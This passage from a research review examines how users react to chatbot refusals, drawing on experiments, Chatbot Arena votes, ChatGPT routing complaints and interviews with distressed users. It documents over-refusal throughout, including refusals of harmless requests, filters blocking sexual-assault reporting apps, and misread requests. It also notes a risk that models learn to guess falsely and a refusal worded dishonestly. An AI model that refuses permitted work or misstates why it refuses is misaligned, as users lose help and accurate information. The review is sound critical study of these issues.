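Participants rated direct refusals a full point more appropriate when they had a malicious motive than when they had a benign one. They rated full answers more appropriate when their motive was benign, but by a smaller margin. The fit between reply and motive had an eta squared of 0.013, far below that for strategy but about thirty times that for motive alone.

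Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives react more negatively to being refused than people with benign ones. The averages for satisfaction and ethical appropriateness contradict this for direct refusals, explained refusals and redirection. They disagree because the regression has one term for a reply that does not suit the motive and other terms for each combination of strategy and motive. Strategy and motive together determine whether a reply is suitable, so these terms overlap completely and mean little individually. The table uses their sums, which do have a clear meaning.

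Even so, participants with malicious motives preferred full answers. They rated full compliance 5.8 for ethical appropriateness and direct refusal 4.1. Taken literally, these ratings mean that people who intended harm thought it more ethical for the chatbot to help them than to refuse. Two features of the experiment make this result less alarming.

One limitation is that participants played assigned roles. Someone paid to imagine being a blackmailer has no victim in mind and gains nothing from the answer. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in role, and those who did may have reported what they thought a blackmailer would like. Role-play can show how well people think a reply fits a described purpose, but not how people with that purpose would react or how a person feels when refused something they need.

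The other is that the information was harmless. The researchers screened every reply for harmful content, and many of the requests would be absurd to refuse. In one, the user asked about the benefits of a balanced diet in order to write a misleading advertisement. A participant could reasonably think that the chatbot should answer that question for anybody and that the writer would be to blame for the advertisement. The ratings therefore bear mostly on over-refusal and do not show that people want chatbots to explain how to build a weapon.

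The strongest predictor of the ratings was how well participants thought a reply matched their expectations. Its eta squared for satisfaction was 0.733, compared with 0.000 for motive. The values for different predictors add up to more than 1, so each must be the share a predictor explains of the variation left after the others have accounted for theirs.

The result seems to support expectancy violations theory, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of strategy. The researchers assigned the strategies, whereas participants themselves rated how well the reply matched their expectations, on the same screen as their satisfaction. Someone annoyed by a reply would probably give it low ratings on both. The question also asked how much information "should be shared", which concerns what people want from a chatbot more than what they predict it will do. Participants answered after seeing the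 reply, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's behaviour may have influenced their view of what it should have done.

### Refusals compared with false answers

In that experiment the chatbot could always have given a good answer, but often the alternative to a refusal is a mistake. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people's reactions to true answers, false answers and refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. The chatbot refused because it lacked knowledge, not for ethical reasons, so the study tests how people react when a chatbot admits a limit instead of guessing.

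The researchers took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Some questions were about health or law, such as what to take for a viral infection and whether American lawyers may lie for a client. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a true and a false answer to each question, both two short sentences long. The false answer to the question about lawyers was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

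In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each read 18 of the questions and their replies. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance but displayed them as though the system were typing. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two other groups saw two refusals and eight answers of each kind, and another two saw four refusals and seven answers of each kind. The researchers based the higher refusal rate, 22%, on a benchmark in which one model fully refused 23.4% of harmless requests.

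At each refusal rate, one group read only that the system could not answer the question. The other group also read a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5 and the accuracy of every answer on a similar scale.

The table gives each group's average satisfaction. The last column averages all 18 replies, allowing for how many of each kind the group saw.

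| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown | 3.38 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, by between 1.1 and 1.8 points. They still rated true answers as more accurate than false ones, at about 3.9 compared with 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends partly on getting a definite answer, not only on its perceived accuracy. They warn that training models on such ratings may teach them to guess rather than admit ignorance.

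This does not mean that people prefer an answer they know to be false. The false answers' accuracy rating of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was unsure about them, and some presumably believed them. A stricter test would include only the answers each participant had rated inaccurate. Asked afterwards whether they would rather get some answer than none, participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed (3.03).

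The task also favoured answers. The instructions said the study was about how well people could judge the accuracy of texts, and a refusal gave them no text to judge. Participants also didn't have to act on what they read, whereas a person who took the wrong medicine because of a false answer would probably wish the chatbot had refused. Prewritten replies keep everything else equal by showing everyone the same wording, but they also prevent people from responding as they normally might, such as by rephrasing the question or asking the chatbot why it refused.

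### When explanations stopped helping

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the chatbot refused twice, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when it refused four times. The second increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two increases was statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues infer that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but cannot make up for repeated refusals.

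Repetition might also explain the result. The researchers used only two reasons, in fixed wording, so people who saw two refusals read each reason once and people who saw four read each one twice. On the second reading, a reason may have sounded like a stock phrase. If so, varied and specific explanations might help for longer. An experiment to test this would have to vary the number of refusals and give a new reason each time.

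People rated unexplained refusals almost the same whether there were two or four. Frequency may still matter, because the rating with two refusals was already 1.23 and the lowest possible was 1, which left little room for a further fall. The average over all 18 replies did fall with frequency, from 3.38 with no refusals to 2.91 with four unexplained ones. That fall came entirely from the low scores of the refusals, because satisfaction with the other answers hardly changed.

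A bare refusal also leaves users to guess its cause. A participant who asked what to take for a viral infection and read that the system was unable to answer could have suspected a rule against medical advice. Nahar and colleagues intended these as technical refusals, but only the groups that received a reason were told this. Explanations may have helped partly by ruling out the suspicion that the chatbot was withholding an answer it could have given. The researchers did not ask participants why they thought the chatbot had refused.

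Refusals did not improve participants' opinion of the chatbot's remaining answers, although a chatbot that stays silent when it is unsure ought to be more reliable when it does answer. Participants rated true answers at 3.98 for accuracy when the chatbot never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did, with no significant difference between any of the groups. They also did not think that a chatbot that refused was more confident in its other answers.

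Participants were right not to take the refusals as a sign of care, because the researchers had chosen them without regard to how reliable the system was, and half of its remaining answers were still false. The result shows that people do not automatically credit a chatbot with caution when it refuses, but leaves open whether they would learn to if its refusals did spare them mistakes. They could find that out only by checking its answers.

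### Opinions of a reply and of the chatbot

After all 18 replies, participants rated the system as a whole, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring trust. The 13 items included whether the system was trustworthy, believable, reliable, likable, competent and useful, and whether the participant intended to use it in future. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The group that saw no refusals rated the system an average of 0.09 points higher than the others did on a five-point scale.

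So people strongly disliked individual refusals but thought no worse of the system. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues with a similar result, in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave one. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that refusals reduce trust, at least when a system refuses only a few times and does so because it lacks knowledge.

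The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.09 runs from −0.10 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with a modest loss of trust as well as a small gain. The researchers also combined the 13 items into a single score. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two items. Even so, a fall in moral trust might not show in that score if ratings of the system's usefulness held steady.

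The effect of refusals varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, meaning their desire for definite answers and discomfort with uncertainty, which they had reported in a questionnaire before the experiment. Those who scored one standard deviation above the average rated the system 0.41 points higher if it never refused. Those who scored one standard deviation below rated it 0.24 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Similar refusals may therefore put off some users and leave others indifferent or even favourably impressed.

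People with a high need for closure, who most preferred a system that never refused, were also slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. A developer who reduced refusals to please them would expose them to more errors, which they would be less likely to catch. Nahar and colleagues suggest giving these users fuller explanations or clearer next steps instead.

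The stable opinion of the system seems to conflict with the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose participants were about three points less likely to want to continue using a chatbot after a direct refusal than after a full answer. The timing of the question probably explains much of this. Zheng and colleagues' participants answered immediately after each reply, when they had only the refusal to judge by, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants gave their opinion after 18 replies, at least 14 of which were answers. Each person in the earlier experiment could also compare full answers with refusals, having received both. In the later one, people who saw refusals had no way of knowing that another group saw none.

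The refusals were also ethical in the earlier experiment and technical in the later one. If ethical refusals put users off more, which is one of Pasch's predictions, the two sets of results would be consistent. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to test this. A new experiment could test it by giving people the same series of questions and the same number of refusals, varying only whether the chatbot cites missing knowledge or a rule, and asking about moral and performance trust at the end.

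Both experiments recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In Nahar and colleagues' sample, 73% used AI tools at least a few times a week, and 64% had a university degree. Random assignment makes comparisons between groups sound for people like these, but it does not show how the results would differ for people in other countries or for people who rarely use chatbots and have not yet learned to expect refusals. Unlike U5, none of the participants had come to the chatbot with a worry of their own.

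Neither experiment measured trust over time or brought participants back to see whether those who had been refused would ask the chatbot anything again. Participants typically spent about a quarter of an hour on either experiment. Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, and one short session with an unfamiliar chatbot can't test that. A person might forgive two refusals in one sitting but lose patience if the same two happened every week, or might get used to them and learn which questions to take elsewhere.

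## Users' choices and reactions on live systems

The participants in these experiments judged replies to requests that researchers had chosen. On Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed LMArena, people enter their own requests, see replies from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site ranks models by these votes, and Pasch used them to study how users judge refusals.

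The dataset contained 57,477 conversations. Pasch excluded conversations with more than one user message, because a later message might rephrase the request or try to talk the model out of refusing. That left 49,938 comparisons with 99,876 replies, too many to label by hand. Pasch therefore searched for conversations containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI model", labelled 3,500 replies from them, and trained a language model, RoBERTa-Large, to reproduce the labels.

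Each reply received one of five labels: ethical refusal, technical refusal, ethical disclaimer, technical disclaimer or normal reply. A reply that cited both a rule and a missing ability counted as ethical. A refusal that offered alternatives still counted as a refusal. The classifier's label matched Pasch's on 88% of the replies held back from training.

The classifier probably mislabeled fewer than 1% of the 87,000 or so normal replies as ethical refusals. Refusals are so rare that a 1% error rate would mean about a third of the 2,655 it found were actually normal replies. Normal replies win about a third of the time, so a group containing that many of them should win at least a tenth of its comparisons with other normal replies. The replies labeled ethical refusals won 4%.

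### How refusals fared

A reply's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which the user voted for it. Ties don't count as wins, so an average reply wins about a third of the time, not half. The last column of the table comes from a regression that compares each type of reply with a normal reply. It controls for which two models were competing, the type of the other model's reply, how long both replies were and how closely they matched the prompt.

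| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply | Change in win rate, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% | −7.3 points |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% | −9.8 points |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% | −21.4 points |
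| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% | −37.5 points |

Ethical refusals did worst, which matches one of Pasch's two rival predictions. The regression puts their drop in win rate at 37.5 points, more than the 28-point gap between the raw rates of 36% and 8%. This is probably because when one model refuses a request, the other often refuses too, and a refusal is easier to beat than an answer. Subtracting 37.5 points from 36% would give a win rate below zero, an impossible value that a linear regression can produce. The estimate means only that an ethical refusal almost never beats an answer.

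Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, which would more than double the average of 8%. But extra length was associated with a gain of about 8 points across replies of all types, so users may simply prefer long replies. A long refusal is also more likely to contain an alternative the user can use. Among technical refusals, length made no significant difference.

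Pasch also measured how specific each refusal was, using a program to score how close it was in meaning to the prompt. Scoring one standard deviation closer raised the win rate by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 points for technical ones. Mentioning the subject of the request therefore seems to help a little, though such a refusal would still usually lose.

To see whether users accept refusals of dangerous requests, Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's Moderation API. The API left 70% of them unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of these prompts were presumably refused unnecessarily, but an automatic filter can also miss harmful requests, so 70% is not the rate of over-refusal.

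Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Pasch concludes that users are more accepting of refusals when the request is clearly inappropriate, though refusals of flagged prompts still lost about four times as often as they won. These figures do not account for whether the other model also refused. Refusals of flagged prompts may lose less often because both models refuse plainly illegal requests, leaving no answer for users to prefer. The higher share of ties for flagged prompts (45% against 38%) fits this explanation.

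### Resentment at being judged, or a preference for any answer

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because users feel patronised or suspected. A simpler explanation is that people vote for whichever reply they can use. Technical refusals help separate these explanations because they give no answer but imply no judgement, and their penalty is 21.4 points. The lack of an answer could therefore account for more than half of the penalty for ethical refusals, leaving about 16 points that resentment might account for.

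Disclaimers also help test whether users resent moral comments, because a reply with an ethical disclaimer comments on the morality of a request and then attempts it. If users resented the comment, these replies should do clearly worse than replies with a technical disclaimer. Replies with ethical disclaimers lost 7.3 points and those with technical disclaimers lost 9.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Moral remarks therefore seem to do little harm when an answer follows.

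The remaining 16 points may also have causes other than resentment. When one model declines to give today's gold price and the other invents a figure, the user may prefer the honest admission. But if one model refuses to tell a rude joke and the other tells it, the refusal has withheld an answer that was plainly available. Ethical refusals may therefore withhold more of value on average, regardless of their tone.

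The labels also do not isolate judgemental wording. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal, the bare apology to someone asking how to hack a computer, neither reproaches the user nor gives a reason, whereas the example of a technical refusal does give a reason. If this pattern is common, part of the gap comes from whether the refusal is explained. Explanations also made refusals more acceptable in the experiments by Zheng and Nahar and their colleagues.

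Most of the penalty is what one would expect if people simply want an answer. Some users may well resent being judged, but votes alone cannot show this because the site did not ask users to explain their votes.

### Who votes, and on which models

Arena users choose to compare chatbots, and some of them test which requests a model will comply with. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) analysed conversations released by LMSYS, the group that built Chatbot Arena, and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing improper requests. A tester trying to get past the safeguards will vote for the model that complies, and that vote doesn't show how a worried person would react to a refusal. Dropping the longer conversations removed some of these tests, but a test can also be a single message.

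The same study compared the LMSYS conversations with WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the LMSYS replies it sampled and less than 1% of those from WildChat. In both collections, refusals were not noticeably more common before negative feedback than before positive feedback or in a random sample. People in an ordinary chat have no second reply to compare, which may explain why the heavy penalty in the Arena votes doesn't appear here. Users who give up after a refusal also leave no feedback. And at a rate of 2.5%, a sample of 1,000 replies contains only about 25 refusals, too few to reveal a modest difference.

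Pasch posted the first version of the paper in January 2025, so the models it covers date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since changed how their models refuse. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a later public release of about 136,000 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. Anyone could apply the same classifier to those votes, although these are also more than a year old.

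Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, also used LMArena votes, but studied how refusals affect competition. They estimated a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. Users chose whether to send a risky prompt and which language model's reply they preferred, given that some would refuse. Proprietary models gave better replies but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

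This suggests that people might keep a strict chatbot for most things and take certain questions to another. The market shares are estimated from votes, though, and Arena voters lose nothing by switching, whereas a person who has confided in one chatbot for months would have to start again with another.

These votes do not measure trust. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that preference rankings tend to reward perceived helpfulness and give only weak incentives for honesty, accuracy and safety. A user could therefore vote against a refusal and still think the model behaved responsibly. An Arena vote also would not record a reaction like U5's.

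### ChatGPT's routing of emotional conversations

Complaints about live products at least come from people who had something at stake. One of the best-documented cases began on 2 September 2025 with OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

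OpenAI was under pressure to act. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that some of the company's models had endorsed users' delusional thinking, and that it faced a lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The report adds that OpenAI had trained its GPT-5 models in safe completion, so switching a user to one of them was not in itself a refusal.

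Many users objected when testing started in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley explained that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out was much broader than the acute distress in the original announcement.

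*OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) describes paying customers who objected to being switched, without notice or consent, from the model they had picked, often GPT-4o, to another. Users would not think to ask about the switch unless they already suspected it. For some, then, the hidden switch violated their expectations more than what the reply withheld.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026 by people campaigning to keep GPT-4o. A language model sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. Routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions were the main subject of 7.9% of these. The most common theme, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's handling of the dispute and whether users could trust the company.

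Nearly half of the classified posts made a demand, and a post could make more than one. Of the posts with demands, 46% called for accountability, meaning that OpenAI should disclose, explain and take responsibility for major changes. Another 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 21% wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse its interventions in the model's behaviour.

Users who posted against the interventions complained more about getting worse replies than about a damaged relationship with GPT-4o. In 39% of these posts, the writer argued that no other model was an adequate substitute, and in 30% the writer cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies. Only 12% mentioned trust in GPT-4o, emotional support or a relationship with it.

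However, among all posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, the most common reason was trust and relationships, at 37%. The campaign thus included people who trusted the model and people who distrusted the company that controlled it, and some probably did both. A survey question about trust in "ChatGPT" would mix these attitudes.

Wu's figures are provisional. So far, the comparison with human coding covers only the reasons and relies on one researcher coding 200 posts. The average account posted almost ten times, so a committed minority could have written much of the material. The hashtag also selected people who wanted GPT-4o back, so the data can't show how many users never noticed the switch or were glad of it.

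The anger also had causes other than routing. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after protests. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 posts with the same hashtag from 6 to 14 August, weeks before routing began. Many people who objected in September were therefore already suspicious of OpenAI, and the routing may have hurt their trust more than other users'.

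### What complaints and ratings can show

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) used 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 to compare opinion before and after each new model. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points around the release of GPT-5. Complaints about trust and reliability, and about limits and censorship, became less common after its successor, GPT-5.1.

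That may reflect a partial recovery of trust, but the study only counts what people wrote about. Users may have stopped complaining because the chatbot improved, because they got used to it or because they left. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also find that posts about trust became rarer after the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, and they attribute this to people having newer things to discuss.

Complaints about other problems can also be mistaken for a reaction to refusals. Sentiment in the Reddit data fell most sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, when the negative share rose by 16 points. Some users objected that R1 refused political questions or deleted its answers, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute most of the anger to errors and downtime as many new users overloaded the service.

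This weakness is worse in app-store ratings. A user may give one star because of a refusal, a price rise or a crash, and unless they write a review, nobody can tell which. A sudden drop in ratings on the day of an update is good evidence that the update annoyed people, but it does not show that they believe the chatbot less or will stop confiding in it.

Individual complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in averages. In *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user who wrote fan fiction with ChatGPT reported being interrupted when trying to describe a hug between two characters. The user supported protecting minors and objected only to applying the same limits to adults. If the account is accurate, the interruption was a clear case of over-refusal, whether the router, a filter or the model itself caused it.

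Briefly's *Google Gemini update breaks content filters*, a summary of a May 2025 report in The Register, describes a failure with more serious consequences. Jack Darcy, a software developer, had built apps on Google's Gemini that helped survivors of sexual assault turn their experiences into structured reports. Google gave developers settings to relax its filters, but after an update the model blocked the material anyway. Other developers could check a complaint like this by sending the same text with the same settings, but that method would not work for a user's sense that a chatbot has grown cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that second complaint about GPT-4o's successors and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

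Complaints can also include users' reasons, which Arena votes don't record. Andrew Grush (2026), a technology journalist, wrote in *I used to love Claude* that the newer models often seemed to think he was asking about something more nefarious than he was. His complaint is an example of the resentment Pasch suspected. Grush had already considered leaving for Gemini, which he thought was better value, but had hesitated largely because Claude was so good at following long conversations. With the newer models, he no longer felt that he was talking to a collaborator.

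## Interviews and surveys of people who bring distress to chatbots

People annoyed enough to complain online seldom explain what they had wanted from the chatbot, but interviewers can ask them. Tang and colleagues interviewed six users at length, including U5, whose remark about drinking got him a referral to a doctor. They also interviewed ten people who work or train in mental health, including therapists, psychologists and peer support specialists, and asked them to judge refusals that users had described.

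In August 2025, before the interviews, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals in the United States. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused by a chatbot when seeking support, so the survey used written scenarios to collect ratings. The researchers based these scenarios on 11 news articles and 7 social media posts, chosen from 2,791 search results. People rarely post about refusals they thought sensible, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios lean towards bad experiences.

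Respondents rated the psychological effect of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the effect over the first minutes or hours and 4.07 for the effect over days, weeks or longer.

These averages are close to neutral, which is surprising because the scenarios came largely from complaints. The differences between them are weak evidence. Tang and colleagues report no significance test, and individual ratings varied widely (standard deviations of 1.92 for users and 1.70 for professionals). If each person counts once, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 0.5, larger than the gap. Users also rated scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots, while professionals rated a random selection, so the groups may have judged different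 refusals. The long-term ratings are guesses about how a stranger would feel weeks later, and neither group rated trust.

### What people expected, and what set off the refusal

The interviews are more informative. Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases: the expectations a person brings, the message that triggers the refusal, the wording of the refusal, the referral that often comes with it, and the aftermath.

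One man, U2, had come to think of ChatGPT as something like a friend after reading newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbot characters and hearing acquaintances describe wonderful conversations. He was angry when it declined to discuss something, because a friend is "supposed to talk to me about everything". U3 saw the chatbot as a tool and knew that a safety rule had stopped it from helping him in an online quarrel. He still felt "kind of betrayed" because he had assumed it was on his side.

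U1 used ChatGPT for administrative tasks until one of her parents died in an accident, and then began to talk to it about her grief. She has a disability, and she talked to ChatGPT partly to save her limited energy for the people she was able to see. Mayer and colleagues predicted that benevolence would matter more as a relationship develops. The reactions of U1 and U2 fit that prediction, but six interviews are too few to test it.

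The professionals worried that nothing had prepared users for such a refusal. One of them, MHP4, pointed out that the rules between therapists and patients took a long time to emerge, partly in response to professionals who abused their patients. She tells every patient that she must act if she becomes very worried that they will kill themselves, so they know the limit before they confide in her. U2, by contrast, discovered ChatGPT's limit after he had come to rely on it.

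Chatbots often refused because they had misread the request. U6 used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide as well as for her mental health. When she was considering ritual uses of a prayer, it told her that it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do. At other times it said that it could not help but offered to talk about fiction. She found these replies insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks". In the experiments by Wester and colleagues, people generally appreciated refusals that steered them towards something else. U6's account suggests that it matters what the chatbot offers instead, since an offer to discuss fiction implies that her religious practice is fiction.

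A refusal can also end a conversation before anyone learns what the person needs. In one scenario, a user asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. MHP1, a therapist, understood why the chatbot would disengage, but said that a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. She imagined someone whose landlord had offered to waive the rent in exchange for it. That person needs help with housing, but this would not come up if the chatbot refused as soon as the user mentioned meth.

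### Shame, abandonment and the case for open refusals

Users described feeling ashamed or abandoned after chatbot refusals. U1 recalled feeling awful the first time a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate, and said that many people experience such messages as blame. U2 felt he was losing a friend when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him, and U6 saw a refusal as another example of society not looking after people properly. MHP2, a therapist, thought that someone who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

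Better wording might prevent the shame. U1 preferred a message from Replika, a companion app, in which the chatbot apologised and said that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. This makes the user feel better by blaming the system instead of them, but if a rule is the real obstacle, it is somewhat dishonest because it presents an ethical refusal as a technical one. Different wording would not help U2 much, because U2 was upset that the conversation had stopped.

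U1 also distinguished "hard" refusals, such as flatly saying the chatbot cannot help, from "soft" ones, which change the topic. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers. After long use, she had learned to spot their stock phrases in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, a disguise she called camouflage. She could no longer be sure whether she was getting the voice she had come to rely on or one shaped by a safety rule. She preferred hard refusals, despite the shame, because they made it clear that something she had said had triggered the system.

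Her preference conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' finding that participants rated vague partial answers far higher than direct refusals. But each participant saw only one such answer, whereas U1 had seen enough soft refusals to recognise them. If other long-term users also learn to recognise them, single-session ratings will overstate how well soft refusals work.

### Why professionals still favoured referral

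Users' views of referrals depended on whether they could use them. U2 lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and he wished he had listened sooner. U1 was afraid that calling 988, the American crisis line, might bring the police to her door, and she remembered the service checking her location. Tang and colleagues confirm that crisis lines can trace callers and involve the police when they detect imminent danger. U1 had also read suggestions to take a walk outside, which ignored her disability. U5 compared his referral to a painkiller label that tells people to see a doctor if a headache lasts more than three days, advice he thought almost nobody follows.

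The professionals knew that referrals could hurt. MHP1 said that giving someone only a crisis number could make them feel "the AI is hanging up on them". Most still supported referring people to human care. MHP6 argued from the principle of doing no harm that deferring to a human is safest, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's response. MHP9 added that a chatbot cannot observe a person's mood as a professional in the same room can. MHP6 answered the objection that a referral may feel like rejection by saying that people can misread any other response too.

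That is a good argument against letting a chatbot improvise therapy in a crisis. It is a weaker argument for having the chatbot give only a referral, because it could first acknowledge what the person has said. It also hardly applies to U5, who was not in crisis. The professionals may have been thinking of the worst cases, for which they would be held responsible in their own work, while the users were thinking of their own situations.

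California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court but take little account of the person.

U2 later accepted that ChatGPT had stopped him for a reason. U3 also decided that it was only a machine trying to be safe, but he still felt that nobody could help him. U6 took her questions to Google's Gemini, but it could not go as deep as she wanted. Human professionals face similar reactions. MHP6 described clients who learn that their suicidal plans cannot stay confidential and then refuse to say more, for fear of another call to the police. A therapist can work to repair the relationship afterwards, but MHP6 doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

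### A survey of people at higher risk

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a larger and more recent study, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked people with serious problems what they want from chatbots. They analysed Reddit posts, then turned the themes into a questionnaire for 202 adults in the United States. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had experienced at least one of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient care, or symptoms or treatment of a diagnosed condition. In that year, 51.5% had suicidal thoughts.

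Most participants (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Many feared judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%), as U5 did, and fewer said they could not afford professional support (30.7%). About one in five was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, so advice to contact one directs them towards what they fear. One participant explained that nobody would be there to watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they had to go into hospital.

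The questionnaire listed 15 things a chatbot might do and asked respondents whether they had experienced each at least rarely. Respondents who had experienced a behavior then said whether a chatbot should behave that way. The table shows eight of the 15 behaviors.

| What the chatbot did | Had experienced it | Should | It depends | Should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped organise the person's thoughts | 96.5% | 87.1% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
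| Was warm and appropriately validating | 97.5% | 81.5% | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89.1% | 80.3% | 18.0% | 1.7% |
| Suggested a friend, relative or peer | 85.1% | 73.7% | 24.0% | 2.3% |
| Promised confidentiality | 47.5% | 69.9% | 17.2% | 12.9% |
| Gave generic or repetitive replies | 81.2% | 8.1% | 27.5% | 64.4% |
| Agreed with everything | 73.8% | 6.8% | 24.7% | 68.5% |
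| Encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour | 28.2% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 74.5% |

Generic replies were almost as common as referrals and far less welcome. People who had received more of them also reported more bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone after a conversation, with a correlation of 0.37 after adjusting for how distressed they were and how often they used chatbots. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that developers should treat generic replies as a safety problem as well as an annoyance. The correlation does not show that the replies caused the bad outcomes, since people who feel worse after a conversation may also remember the replies as more generic than they were.

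Participants also rated the importance of seven qualities from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations rated highest, at 4.46, followed by openness about the limits of privacy, at 4.34. Practical guidance, respectful disagreement, noticing a crisis, and asking what kind of help the person wants came next. Emotional warmth rated lowest, at 3.99.

An average of 3.99 still corresponds to "very important", so these people did want warmth. Nearly all of them had already received it, so they may have taken it for granted. The ranking suggests that users at higher risk will accept a chatbot that admits its limits. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, honesty about limits and privacy belongs to integrity, while warmth is closer to benevolence. The questionnaire measured what people considered important, not whether they trusted the chatbot, so it cannot show that honesty would raise their trust.

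Honesty and reassurance can also conflict. Of the people whose chatbot had promised confidentiality, 69.9% thought it should make that promise. A chatbot generally cannot do so honestly, because it cannot guarantee that nobody else will ever read the conversation.

### Who wants a handover

Varadarajan and colleagues then asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it." Participants ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate. Three offer crisis resources or a handover to a person, and the other three keep the conversation going or tailor the help. The table uses invented ranks to show how the researchers turned a ranking into a score.

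| Reply | Type | Invented rank |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources | Resources or handover | 1 |
| Show standard crisis resources immediately | Resources or handover | 3 |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Resources or handover | 5 |
| Ask a few safety questions, then give tailored next steps | Engagement | 2 |
| Ask what help the person wants and stay present while offering options | Engagement | 4 |
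| Carry on, and give resources only on request or in clear danger | Engagement | 6 |

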